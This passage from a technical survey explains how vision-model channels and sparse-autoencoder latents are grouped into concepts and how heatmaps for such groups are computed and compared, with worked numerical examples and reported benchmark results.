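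Recording only the maximum discards the position, so clustering groups channels that respond to the same images, even if they respond in different places. Suppose we have three photographs: our Labrador, a close-up of a short-haired dog's head, and a rug with no dog. Suppose also that the maximum responses are 4, 4 and 0 for the ear channel, 3, 3 and 0 for the snout channel, and 5, 1 and 5 for the fur channel. With two clusters, ear and snout go together because they respond to the same photographs, and fur is alone. The region for the ear and snout group is the dog's head. NMF on the Labrador's positions with k = 3 would instead separate ear from snout, because they respond in different places. Clustering by image therefore tends to find whole objects, while factoring by position tends to find parts.

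The two approaches performed about equally well at finding whole objects. Collins and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region in photographs from 20 classes and counted it as correct if its IoU with a box around the object exceeded 0.5. Their method, using a single group, was correct in 42.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% and 42.0% for two versions of the clustering method.

Clustering has trouble with polysemantic channels because it must put each channel, with all its meanings, into one group. If a channel responds to both dogs and violins, a dog group that contains it may highlight a violin. NMF can divide the channel between two mixes. Neither method accounts for how later layers use the channels, and two channels that respond alike can have opposite effects on the answer.

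### Grouping by contribution to the answer

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, choose groups by their relevance to a class. Their groups are subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of channels. Let a be the column of activations at one position. An orthogonal matrix U rotates a into new coordinates, which they divide into K blocks, U₁ to U_K. Rotating back gives the original column, so inserting these two steps into the network doesn't change its output. But attribution can now stop at the new coordinates and give each block a relevance:

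Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

The vector c measures how strongly the class score responds to each channel. With LRP, each entry is the channel's relevance divided by its activation. Suppose the activations are a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1), so the two channels have relevances of 3 and 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the direction that weights both channels equally has all the relevance, 4, and the direction that measures their difference has none.

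Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) finds several groups. Chormai and colleagues collect 10,000 columns for each class, from 20 positions in each of 500 images. They start with a random rotation and adjust it to increase an objective that combines the positive relevances in two steps. First, for each subspace, they average the squared relevances over the data and take the square root. This rewards relevance concentrated in a few columns. For example, values of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. Second, they average the square roots of these results across subspaces and square that average. This rewards an even division between subspaces, so 4 and 0 now give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. The resulting subspaces each matter a great deal for some columns but about equally overall.

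A backward pass through each subspace gives its conditional heatmap. Under some assumptions, these heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap for the class. Chormai and colleagues set the number of subspaces by hand, at K = 4. For one "basketball" photograph, the four heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

They also tested how quickly the class score falls when patches are removed in the order given by the four heatmaps together. A lower result is better. On the VGG-16 network with LRP, the ordinary heatmap scored 5.97, and the subspaces scored as follows:

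| Choice of four subspaces | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 |
| Channels grouped by *Network Dissection* labels | 3.36 |
| Same objective, with activations in place of c | 3.20 |
| DRSA | 2.81 |

Random subspaces account for about 60% of the improvement, so dividing the explanation at all provides much of the benefit. Using the model's response rather than just the activations accounts for the last 12%, but it made no difference to the score on a newer network, NFNet-F0.

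*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) applies the same idea across all classes at once. For each of 50,000 images, its method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each activation contributes to the network's highest class score. It then adds up the contributions within each channel and keeps the positive part. An SAE trained on the resulting table learns "modes", which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. CODEC maps a mode onto an image by multiplying the pixels by the part of the class gradient that passes through the mode's main channels.

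Melander and colleagues compared contribution modes with modes learned from activations. In ResNet-50, switching off the channels in a contribution mode lowered accuracy on the matching class more reliably, and removing the class completely took fewer channels. This is direct evidence that contributions are better than activations for finding channels that matter to an answer. It doesn't show that the modes' heatmaps are better, because the experiment intervened on channels, not pixels. The interventions worked less well in a vision transformer.

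### Grouping by text

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups channels by the words that describe them. For each channel, it takes the 100 images with the highest average response and the 100 with the lowest, and encodes them with CLIP. It then finds the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, this direction can be compared with words.

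To explain a class score for one image, TextCAM multiplies each channel's direction by its average activation and its Grad-CAM weight, or the weight from a similar method. The sum of these vectors describes the whole heatmap. TextCAM approximates it with a few phrases from a prepared vocabulary, penalising phrases that mean nearly the same thing, and keeps the top K, usually five. Each channel then goes into one of K groups, chosen to minimise

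J = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − eₖ‖²

where eₖ is the CLIP vector of phrase k, nₖ is the number of channels in its group, and μₖ is the average of their weighted vectors. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so TextCAM first puts each channel with the nearest phrase and then moves single channels between groups for as long as this lowers J. The map for group Gₖ is

Vₖ(p) = Σ_{j ∈ Gₖ} wⱼAⱼ(p)

where wⱼ is the weight of channel j. Every channel belongs to exactly one group, so the K maps add up to the original heatmap. They no longer do after TextCAM sets negative values to zero and rescales each map for display.

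The objective compares a phrase with the average of the group's channels, not with each channel. If the phrase is at (1, 0), channels at (1, 1) and (1, −1) together fit it perfectly because their average is (1, 0). Ordinary k-means would add a squared distance of 1 for each. A channel can therefore be grouped under "feathered" because it offsets another channel's difference from the phrase, and its activations still appear in the "feathered" map.

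Zhao and colleagues support the grouped maps only with examples. In a photograph of an egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlight different parts of the bird. In a numerical test of the phrases on simple rendered scenes, TextCAM picked the right shape or colour from six candidate words in all 200 trials, but this test used the description of the whole heatmap and didn't involve groups. In another experiment, switching off 175 colour-related channels improved a shape classifier's accuracy from 76% to 84%, but the researchers had selected those channels using a classifier trained on colour labels.

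### Collecting SAE latents with the same label

SAE latents are often easier to name than channels, so the simplest way to group them is by name. Grouping is necessary because an SAE may split one concept over several latents. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on an aircraft classifier and examined the patches that activated them most. Two latents responded mainly to fuselage windows, one on business jets and one on airliners. Two others responded to rear landing gear, one on the Boeing 737 and one on the Dash 8. The SAE probably splits concepts this way because training penalises active latents, and one latent for "landing gear on a 737" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for the gear and the aircraft.

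A map for only one of the window latents could miss the windows on half of the aircraft. Including the other latent fixes this but also adds that latent's unrelated responses. Sharma found that none of the eight latents studied in detail responded to just one well-defined part, and the landing-gear latents sometimes fired near engines.

Suppressing a single latent everywhere in the image also had little effect. It lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average and never changed the prediction. Sharma suggests suppressing groups of related latents, since a single latent may understate the importance of a concept. This approach requires no manual outlining, but a person has to name the latents and decide which names mean the same thing.

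### Stability between runs

A group is less useful if it disappears when somebody repeats the analysis. Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that NMF solutions are generally not unique. The Labrador's table, for example, has at least two exact solutions with k = 3, and the activations give no reason to prefer either. One assigns the fur response at the ear to the ear group, so the fur group covers only the flank and the rug. Another keeps the ear group purely "ear" and extends the fur group's region to the ear.

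Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of several methods in *Archetypal SAE*. They treat k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as ways of approximating a table A by ZDᵀ, where D is a dictionary of directions and Z contains the amount of each direction to use. K-means allows one direction per row, PCA requires the directions to be orthogonal, NMF forbids negative values, and an SAE keeps few entries of Z active. To compare two runs, they pair the directions in the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. This average is the stability score, and it equals 1 when the dictionaries are identical.

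They ran each method four times on DINOv2, changing only the random seed. TopK, a common type of SAE, scored 0.54, while two variants of NMF scored 0.93. The NMF variants explained only 55% and 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the TopK SAE. Their own SAE, RA-SAE, requires each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations. It scored 0.93 and explained 89% of the variance. However, its directions lie closer together than those of the TopK SAE, which makes good matches easier to find, so the scores may exaggerate the difference.

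Groups of latents may be more stable than single latents. Melander and colleagues found nearly identical results with different seeds, but only after summing all the modes related to the same class. Larger dictionaries gave more modes per class, but the sums stayed much the same.

| Method | Labels needed | Reuse on new images | Stability between runs | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF on one image | None | No | Solution not unique | Number of groups |
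| Collins and colleagues | None | Shared within the image set | Varies with the starting point | Number of groups, often 3 to 5 |
| CRAFT | The model's own predictions | Yes, for the same class | Solution not unique | Number of groups, layers |
| Clustering channels | None | Yes | Can vary with the starting centres | Number of clusters |
| DRSA | A class to explain | Yes, for the same class | Starts from a random rotation | Number of subspaces, 4 in the tests |
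| CODEC | None | Yes | High for sums of modes | Dictionary size, sparsity threshold |
| TextCAM | A vocabulary | Channel directions only | Depends on images and vocabulary | Number of phrases, usually 5 |
| SAE latents with one label | Names for latents | Yes | 0.54 (TopK) to 0.93 (RA-SAE) on DINOv2 | SAE size, members of each group |

NMF suits a single photograph because it is quick and needs no other images. Comparing regions across many photographs requires a fixed set of groups, such as a CRAFT concept bank or labelled SAE latents. DRSA and CODEC are better for explaining why the model gave an answer.

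The stability scores compare directions, so they don't measure whether two runs highlight the same regions. Two runs can find different directions that highlight the same ear, or similar directions that differ in whether they highlight the rug. Repeating the grouping with several seeds and calculating the IoU between the resulting maps is a useful check before relying on a region.

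## How is one map computed for a whole group?

The easiest way to get a single heatmap for a group, such as the Labrador's ear, snout and fur channels, is to turn the group into one number. Any attribution method that works for one feature then works for the group.

### One number for the group

If the features in a group G have activations zₖ and weights wₖ, the scalar target is

T = Σ_{k ∈ G} wₖzₖ

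One backward pass from T scores every pixel, however many features the group has. Mapping the features separately would take one backward pass each, and adding up those maps would not always give the same result. The map shows which pixels activate the group, but not whether the model used the group.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) builds two such targets from SAE latents. For each photograph and its caption, the SAE takes one vector from DINOv2, one from CLIP's image encoder and one from CLIP's text encoder. Each of these three streams has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share a list of 8,192 latents. SPARC adds up the three encoders' outputs for each latent, keeps the 64 latents with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero in every stream. During training, each stream's latents must reconstruct that stream's vector and those of the other two.

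A latent is meant to have the same meaning in all three streams. To check this, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images that activated each latent most in each stream and compared the images' labels across streams. The overlap averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell to 0.26 when 64 latents were selected separately for each stream.

One of the two targets is a sum over a set J of latents that belong to a concept:

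T = Σ_{j ∈ J} zⱼ

In the simplest case, J contains one latent. A map for latent 279 highlighted the cat in a photograph, and "cat" was the word in the caption with the highest score for that latent. For a whole class, J contains every latent that fires at least 50 times for that class. Sharma named the latents for aircraft parts. Selecting latents by class avoids that step but requires images with class labels.

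Requiring a latent to fire for at least 50 images in a class has different effects on common and rare classes. About 6,900 of the latents ever fire, and at most 64 are active for any one image, so an average latent fires for up to 0.9% of images. In a class with 6,000 images, an unrelated latent could reach 50 by chance, while a class with 40 images would get no latents. Comparing how often a latent fires inside and outside the class would be safer.

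A plain sum also gives more weight to latents with large values. If a snout latent usually reaches 10 and an ear latent usually reaches 1, the map will mostly show the snout. Dividing each latent by its average over many images would make the weights more even.

The other target is a dot product between the latents of an image and the latents of a text:

T = Σⱼ zⱼ(image) · zⱼ(text)

Here the text determines the group and its weights. Suppose the caption "a Labrador on a rug" gives a dog latent the value 3, a rug latent 1 and a window latent 0, while the photograph gives them 2, 4 and 5. Then T = 3 · 2 + 1 · 4 + 0 · 5 = 10. The window latent is the most active of the three in the photograph, but it has no effect on the map because the caption doesn't mention a window. With two separately trained SAEs, this product would be meaningless, since latent 279 of one has no connection to latent 279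 of the other. SPARC lets text guide a map in DINOv2, which was never trained on text.

Any other list of weights can replace the text. For example, with the channel weights that *Net2Vec* learns for a concept, T measures how strongly the activations point in that concept's direction.

SPARC's SAE gets one vector for the whole image, so its latents have no feature maps to lay over the photograph. Finding a region therefore requires an attribution map. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compute this map with Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method for transformers, which combines attention weights with their gradients.

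### Starting from the model's answer

To find the pixels that support an answer through the group, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from the answer and adds a filter to the basic LRP rule. At a layer where we have chosen a set θ of channels, Achtibat and colleagues change the relevance that a lower neuron j receives from an upper neuron k to

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Σ_{c ∈ θ} δₖ꜀ · Rₖ

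where δₖ꜀ is 1 if neuron k belongs to channel c and 0 if it doesn't. The sum over θ is therefore 1 for neurons in the chosen channels and 0 for all others. In software, this means multiplying the relevance by a mask of ones and zeros during a single backward pass. Layers without a chosen set have no mask.

The contributions of channels chosen in the same layer add up. In the Labrador example, the ear channel contributes 2 to the "Labrador" score, the snout channel 1.8 and the fur channel 1.1. Choosing ear and snout lets 3.8 through, and choosing all three lets through 4.9. A pixel's score for "ear and snout" is likewise its score for the ear channel plus its score for the snout channel, because the shares below the mask depend only on the forward pass.

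Choosing channels in two different layers has a stricter effect, since relevance has to pass both masks. Suppose the layer below has an "edge" channel and a "brown" channel, and the relevance divides like this:

| Upper channel | Through "edge" | Through "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Snout | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If we choose ear in the upper layer and brown in the lower one, 0.5 remains. If we also choose snout in the upper layer, 1.5 remains. The class is also a condition, on the output layer, so Achtibat and colleagues write the condition for a fur heatmap as "dog ∧ fur", where ∧ means "and".

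This "and" describes the route through the network. For two channels in the same layer, such as ear and snout, the map includes pixels that affect only one of them, so it doesn't show which pixels excite both together.

Conditions in several layers help separate a concept into its parts. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that seems to represent an animal on a branch. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they followed the relevance from that channel to the layers below. Some went to channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and some to channels for colourful feathers, with a separate heatmap for each route.

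The scores in a conditional heatmap add up to the group's total contribution to the answer if the LRP rules preserve relevance. One can also start with a region and find the group behind it by adding up each channel's relevance within that region. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph that VGG-16 had classified as a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a watermark, so they ranked the channels by their relevance there. The top channels responded to the white strokes of written characters. One of them also supported classes such as "whistle" and "mop", whose photographs often had similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so removing it could harm correct answers.

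Another example shows why the calculation has to include the class being explained. Four channels in a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons or keys, and their feature maps for a given photograph looked partly alike. For "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed. Summing the four activations would treat them as one "button" group, whereas the combined conditional heatmap shows where they support or oppose the chosen class.

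CRP also works for models that outline or locate objects. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) change only the starting point. For a model that labels every pixel, they give a starting relevance of 1 to each output pixel where the chosen class scores highest. They can limit these pixels to part of an object, such as the wheels of a bus. For a model that draws boxes, they start from the class score of one box. In one photograph, the model used a "vertical bar" channel to detect a horse, and the conditional heatmap showed that the bars belonged to a hurdle. An ordinary activation map could not have shown this, because it would look the same whichever object in the photograph was being explained.

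### Combining the feature maps

Limiting Grad-CAM's sum of feature maps, weighted by their average gradients αₖ, to a group G gives

L(p) = ReLU(Σ_{k ∈ G} αₖAₖ(p))

*TextCAM* computes the same sum for each of its phrases. One backward pass produces the weights for all the channels, so mapping 50 groups takes hardly more time than mapping one. Each map gives more weight to channels that raise the class score. It shows where the group is active but doesn't identify which pixels cause that activity.

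Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, add a test of each group's region. They start by splitting the channels into groups and computing the map above for each group. They then set the lowest 70% of values in each map to zero, rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. This gives a mask Mg for each group g. The mask is used to mix the photograph I with a heavily blurred copy Ĩ:

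I′g = I ⊙ Mg + Ĩ ⊙ (1 − Mg)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the photograph stays sharp, and where it is 0, only the blur remains. The group's weight is the amount by which the sharp region raises the class score F:

βg = F(I′g) − F(Ĩ)

The final map is ReLU(Σg βgMg). Suppose the "Labrador" score is 0.05 for the blurred photograph, 0.65 when the first group's region is sharp and 0.10 when the second group's region is sharp. The weights are then 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 and 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. A pixel with a value of 0.5 in the first mask and 1 in the second gets 0.5 · 0.60 + 1 · 0.05 = 0.35.

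Group-CAM divides the channels into 32 equal blocks in the order in which the network stores them, so the groups don't represent concepts. With 512 channels, channels 1 to 16 form the first group. The grouping still helps. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of class maps on ImageNet photographs with insertion and deletion tests. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map raises the class score quickly. The deletion test blurs those pixels first, so a good map lowers the score quickly.

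| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 | 13.3 | 0.03 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 11.7 | 38.23 |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 | 11.5 | 2.46 |
| Group-CAM | 56.8 | 12.3 | 0.09 |

RISE uses thousands of random masks, and Score-CAM makes a mask from every feature map. Group-CAM was much faster than both and beat both on insertion but not on deletion. On a smaller set of photographs, Group-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score rose from 50.5 with one group to 53.1 with four and 54.6 with 256, so four arbitrary groups gave more than 60% of the improvement seen with 256. Chormai and colleagues found a similar effect with random subspaces.

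We could replace the arbitrary blocks with meaningful groups, such as those from clustering. Each mask would then be the group's own region, and βg would measure how much that region helps the model. That is not exactly the group's contribution, because every channel in the network can respond to a sharp region. If the fur group's mask covers the Labrador's ear, the fur group gets credit for what the ear channel detects there. Rescaling each mask to between 0 and 1 also lets a group that barely fires have as bright a mask as one that fires strongly.

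When Group-CAM uses a single group with a positive weight and does not remove low values, its map is the same as Grad-CAM's except for scale.

### Passing back shares of a vector

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, treat all the channels at one position as a single vector. Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), asks how much each position in the layer below contributed to that vector. Let vⱼ be the vector at position j before the ReLU. Between one ReLU and the next, a CNN only multiplies and adds, so vⱼ is a sum of contributions from the positions below:

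vⱼ = Σᵢ v̂ᵢ→ⱼ

The sharing ratio of position i is

μᵢ→ⱼ = ⟨v̂ᵢ→ⱼ, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and ‖vⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of vⱼ. A contribution gets a large share if it is long and points in the same direction as the final vector, and a negative share if it points the opposite way.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and the vector at the Labrador's ear gets (4, 0) from the ear flap, (0, 3) from the snout and (0, −1) from the rug. The vector is (4, 2), and the sum of its squares is 20. The shares are:

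- ear flap: (4 · 4 + 0 · 2) / 20 = 0.8
- snout: (0 · 4 + 3 · 2) / 20 = 0.3
- rug: (0 · 4 − 1 · 2) / 20 = −0.1

They add up to 1, as they always do, because the contributions add up to vⱼ.

The sharing ratio averages the shares that the basic LRP rule would assign in each channel, weighting each channel by its squared activation. LRP would divide each channel separately, giving the ear flap all of the first channel and the snout 1.5 times the second. In the average, the first channel has 16/20 of the weight and the second has 4/20. A channel with twice the activation counts four times as much, so the strongest channels largely determine the map.

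Because SRD works with values before the ReLU, a channel at −4 counts as much as a channel at 4, although the ReLU will set it to zero. Han and colleagues designed it this way because they found that inactive neurons carry a lot of information. They recorded which neurons were off while VGG-16 processed a photograph, and which values its pooling layers selected. They then gave the network an empty image and forced the same pattern on it. The network classified 57.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, compared with 69.8% when given the photographs themselves.

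To reach the pixels, SRD repeats the calculation layer by layer. The map F of a vector is the weighted sum of the maps of the vectors below it:

F(vⱼ) = Σᵢ μᵢ→ⱼ F(vᵢ)

The map of an input pixel is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. SRD can build these maps from the bottom up, or start with a relevance of 1 at vⱼ and pass the shares down. Both methods give the same result. Kim and colleagues compute a CNN's effective receptive field for a single image this way.

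SRD always groups all the channels at a position. A map for the vector at the Labrador's ear covers the ear channel, the fur channel and everything else the layer represents there, so it can't separate the ear from its fur. SRD therefore suits questions about a position in the layer more than questions about a concept.

For a class map, Han and colleagues take a weighted sum of the maps of all the vectors in the last convolutional layer. Each vector's weight is its Grad-CAM value for the class minus its average value for all classes, or zero if the difference is negative. Kim and colleagues tested these maps on 752 ImageNet photographs. One of their measures was fidelity, the correlation between the attribution scores and changes in the class score. On ResNet-50, SRD maps with 28 × 28 cells scored 0.142, compared with 0.135 for the best other method. SRD maps with a score for every pixel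 were sharper but scored only 0.082, below Grad-CAM's 0.128. These results don't measure how accurate the map of a single vector is, because they are for whole classes and depend partly on the Grad-CAM weights.

For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues replace SRD with AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention. AttnLRP scores every channel of every input token. To get one score per token, they square the channel scores, add them up and take the square root. Squaring removes the signs, so the map doesn't show which patches lower the response.

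### Weighting every SAE latent

The last approach, Feature-Gradient Attribution, uses all the latents of an SAE to improve a class map for a vision transformer (Šula, 2026, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*). It starts from the method of Chefer and others that SPARC uses, which Šula calls TransMM.

At each self-attention layer, TransMM takes the table A of attention weights, which records how much each token takes from every other token. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's attention heads, which are attention steps that run in parallel. Šula writes the result as

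Ā = I + mean[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺]

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the content that each token keeps. A running table R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

R ← R + ĀR

At the end, the class token's row of R gives a score for each patch.

Feature-Gradient Attribution changes Ā at a few layers. Let fₜ be the SAE latents for patch t, D the matrix that rebuilds the token from them, and gₜ the gradient of the class score with respect to the token. The patch's score is

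sₜ = Σₖ (Dᵀgₜ)ₖ · fₜ,ₖ

The first factor measures how much increasing latent k would raise the class score, and the second measures how active the latent is. A fur latent with a gradient of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. A face latent with a gradient of −0.4 and an activation of 2 subtracts 0.8, so a patch with only these two latents has a score of −0.3.

Next, each score becomes a multiplier, or gate. Šula subtracts the median score of all the patches and divides by a measure of their spread, which gives ŝₜ. The gate is

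wₜ = c^tanh(κŝₜ)

where c sets the strongest possible correction and κ sets how quickly the gate approaches it. With c = 10 and κ = 0.5, a patch at the median has a gate of 1, so nothing changes. A patch two units above the median has a gate of 5.8, and one two units below has a gate of 0.17. The method multiplies each patch's column in Ā by its gate and then continues as usual.

Šula tested the maps on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs, using three layers for each. Faithfulness was measured in three ways. Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches with average values and correlates their total attribution with the change in the class score. SaCo divides the patches into groups by their attribution, replaces one group at a time and checks whether groups with higher attribution have larger effects. Pixel Flipping is a deletion test on patches, so lower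 values are better.

| Images | Measure | TransMM | With SAE gates | With shuffled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Chest X-rays | Pixel Flipping | 93.17 | 83.06 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| Endoscopy | Pixel Flipping | 94.50 | 92.82 | 95.44 |
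| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet | Pixel Flipping | 8.83 | 8.52 | 9.70 |

The gates improved all nine results, by 10% to 43% on SaCo and Faithfulness Correlation and by 2% to 11% on Pixel Flipping. Every improvement was statistically significant except the one on Pixel Flipping for endoscopy. In validation tests, gates based on activations alone helped a little, and gates based on gradients alone usually didn't help.

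For the last column of the table, Šula shuffled the columns of D, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. Most of the improvement disappeared. Šula concludes that the meaning of the latents is essential, but there is a simpler explanation. As *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat, 2026) shows, adding up the scores of all the latents gives

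sₜ = gₜᵀ(Dfₜ)

This is the gradient times the SAE's reconstruction of the token, without the constant term, so two SAEs with completely different latents would produce the same gates if their reconstructions were the same. Shuffling D ruins the reconstruction, so it would do harm whether or not the latents meant anything. A better test of what the SAE adds is to compare the gates with ones computed from the gradient times the original token, which requires no SAE.

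The individual latents do matter if we want to know why a patch's gate is high or low, or if we add up only the latents in a chosen group. Šula looked at the latents behind the largest changes in the ImageNet maps. One responded to faces and lowered the attribution of the wearer's face in photographs of academic gowns. Another responded to animal fur. It raised the attribution of fur for some dog breeds, but in a photograph of a giant panda it lowered the attribution of the fur and made the map less faithful.

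The table below lists the computation each approach requires for one image. Group-CAM also needs a forward pass for each group, and Feature-Gradient Attribution needs a trained SAE for each layer it changes.

| Approach | Target | Backward passes | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of latents | Total activation of the group | One per group | Which pixels make the group fire? |
| Dot product with a text | Image latents weighted by text latents | One per text | Which pixels match the text? |
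| CRP | Class score, through chosen channels | One per set of conditions | Which pixels support the answer through the group? |
| Grad-CAM on a subset | Class score | One for all groups | Where do the group's channels that matter to the class fire? |
| Group-CAM | Class score | One for all groups | Which regions raise the class score when the rest is blurred? |
| SRD | All channels at one position | One, or none if built from the bottom up | Which pixels formed the vector at this position? |
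| Feature-Gradient Attribution | Class score | One | Which patches support the answer, after correction by the SAE? |

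## When does a group's map differ from the sum of its members' maps?

Mapping a whole group in one backward pass saves time. For a weighted sum of activations, it gives the same result as mapping each feature separately and adding up the maps without first clipping, rescaling or otherwise altering them.

### Where the maps add up

The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. For the target T = Σₖ wₖzₖ, this gives

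∂T/∂xᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ

so the group's gradient map is the weighted sum of its members' gradient maps. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ shows that gradient times input behaves the same way. SmoothGrad maps also add up if all the members use the same noisy copies and the maps keep their signs. A similar rule applies to contributions to the model's answer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the contribution of a combination of neurons to a class score is the same combination of the neurons' own contributions.

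With integrated gradients, the map of a sum of features equals the sum of their maps, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property linearity and include it among their axioms for attribution methods. But all the features need the same baseline. Suppose two features both equal the input value x, and x = 5. With a baseline of 0, each feature's map gives x a score of 5, and the map of their sum gives it 10. With a baseline of 5, all these scores are 0. If one feature uses a baseline of 0 and the other uses 5, their scores add up to 5, which matches neither the 10 nor the 0 from the map of the sum. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which changes the path to reflect how the inputs affect one another, likewise proves linearity only for functions that share a path.

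In LRP, the shares passed down depend on the forward pass and the chosen rules, but not on the target, so adding the starting relevances of two features also adds their pixel scores. For the group's map to equal the sum of its members' maps, each member has to start with wₖzₖ. Treating T as an extra neuron and applying LRP-γ to it would break this equality because the rule changes those starting values. In the earlier example, it turned contributions of 6 and −2 into 4.8 and −0.8.

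Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map for a sum of features equals the sum of the features' maps, because the channel weights αₖ are averages of gradients and the feature maps they multiply are the same for every target.

A group's map can equal the sum of its members' maps exactly, even if the scores within each map don't add up to that feature's activation. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, used gradient times activation to compare total attribution with the class score, for 20 class scores in several networks. The correlation was almost perfect for attributions computed at most of the intermediate layers, but fell sharply at the pixels.

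A linear method can still produce incorrect maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorems singling out integrated gradients do so only after fixing the type of method and the path. Plain gradients are also linear, but they miss a cause when the feature has stopped rising, and a group's gradient map inherits its members' errors.

### Two features and four regions

Suppose we divide a photograph into four regions. Feature A has scores of 3, −1, 0 and 0, and feature B has scores of −2, 2, 0 and 1. A negative score means that the region lowers the feature. Here are four ways to combine the maps:

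| Combination | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Which regions raise the total of A and B? |
| Clip negatives, then add | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Which regions raise at least one feature? |
| Clip, rescale each map to a maximum of 1, then add | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Which regions matter most to a feature, relative to its own best region? |
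| Multiply the clipped maps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Which regions raise both features? |

Only the signed sum is the map of the target "A plus B". It gives three regions the same score even though they affect A and B very differently. For example, the bottom right raises B without affecting A, while the top left raises A by 3 and lowers B by 2.

Let P be the sum of the positive scores in a region and N the absolute value of the sum of the negative scores. Clipping before adding gives P. Clipping after adding gives P − N, or zero if that is negative. The two results differ by the smaller of P and N, which is the amount that cancels. This is 2 at the top left and 1 at the top right. Grad-CAM clips after adding up the channels, so the sum of two features' Grad-CAM maps can have higher values than a single Grad-CAM map for the sum of the features, but never lower ones.

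Taking absolute values before adding has a stronger effect. It gives (5, 3, 0, 1), which measures how much each region affects the features in either direction. The top left now scores five times as high as the bottom right, although both have the same effect on the total.

Rescaling changes the target. Dividing A's map by 3 and B's by 2 is equivalent to explaining A/3 + B/2, whose signed map is (0, 0.67, 0, 0.5). The top left has no net effect on this target, but it ties for the highest score after clipping. The divisors also depend on the image, so the same group has a different target in each one.

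Cut-offs also break additivity. If two features each score 1.5 in a region and the cut-off is 2, the region fails in both maps but passes in their sum. The top left passes for A, with a score of 3, but fails in the signed sum. Selvaraju and colleagues use a cut-off of 15% of the map's maximum when they draw boxes around objects. With a relative cut-off, adding a feature that responds strongly in one place can remove other regions from the result.

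### Union and intersection

The union of two regions contains everything that raises either feature. For graded maps, we can take the larger of the two clipped scores in each region, which gives (3, 2, 0, 1). This matches the clipped sum only because no region here raises both features. In a region that did, the sum would be larger than the maximum because it adds both scores.

To compute the intersection, we can multiply the clipped scores or take the smaller one. The intersection can be empty even when the features fire together. For example, an ear channel and a snout channel can both fire on one dog because of pixels in different places. A union is therefore better for groups of parts, while an intersection is better for features that describe the same place, such as "fur" and "golden".

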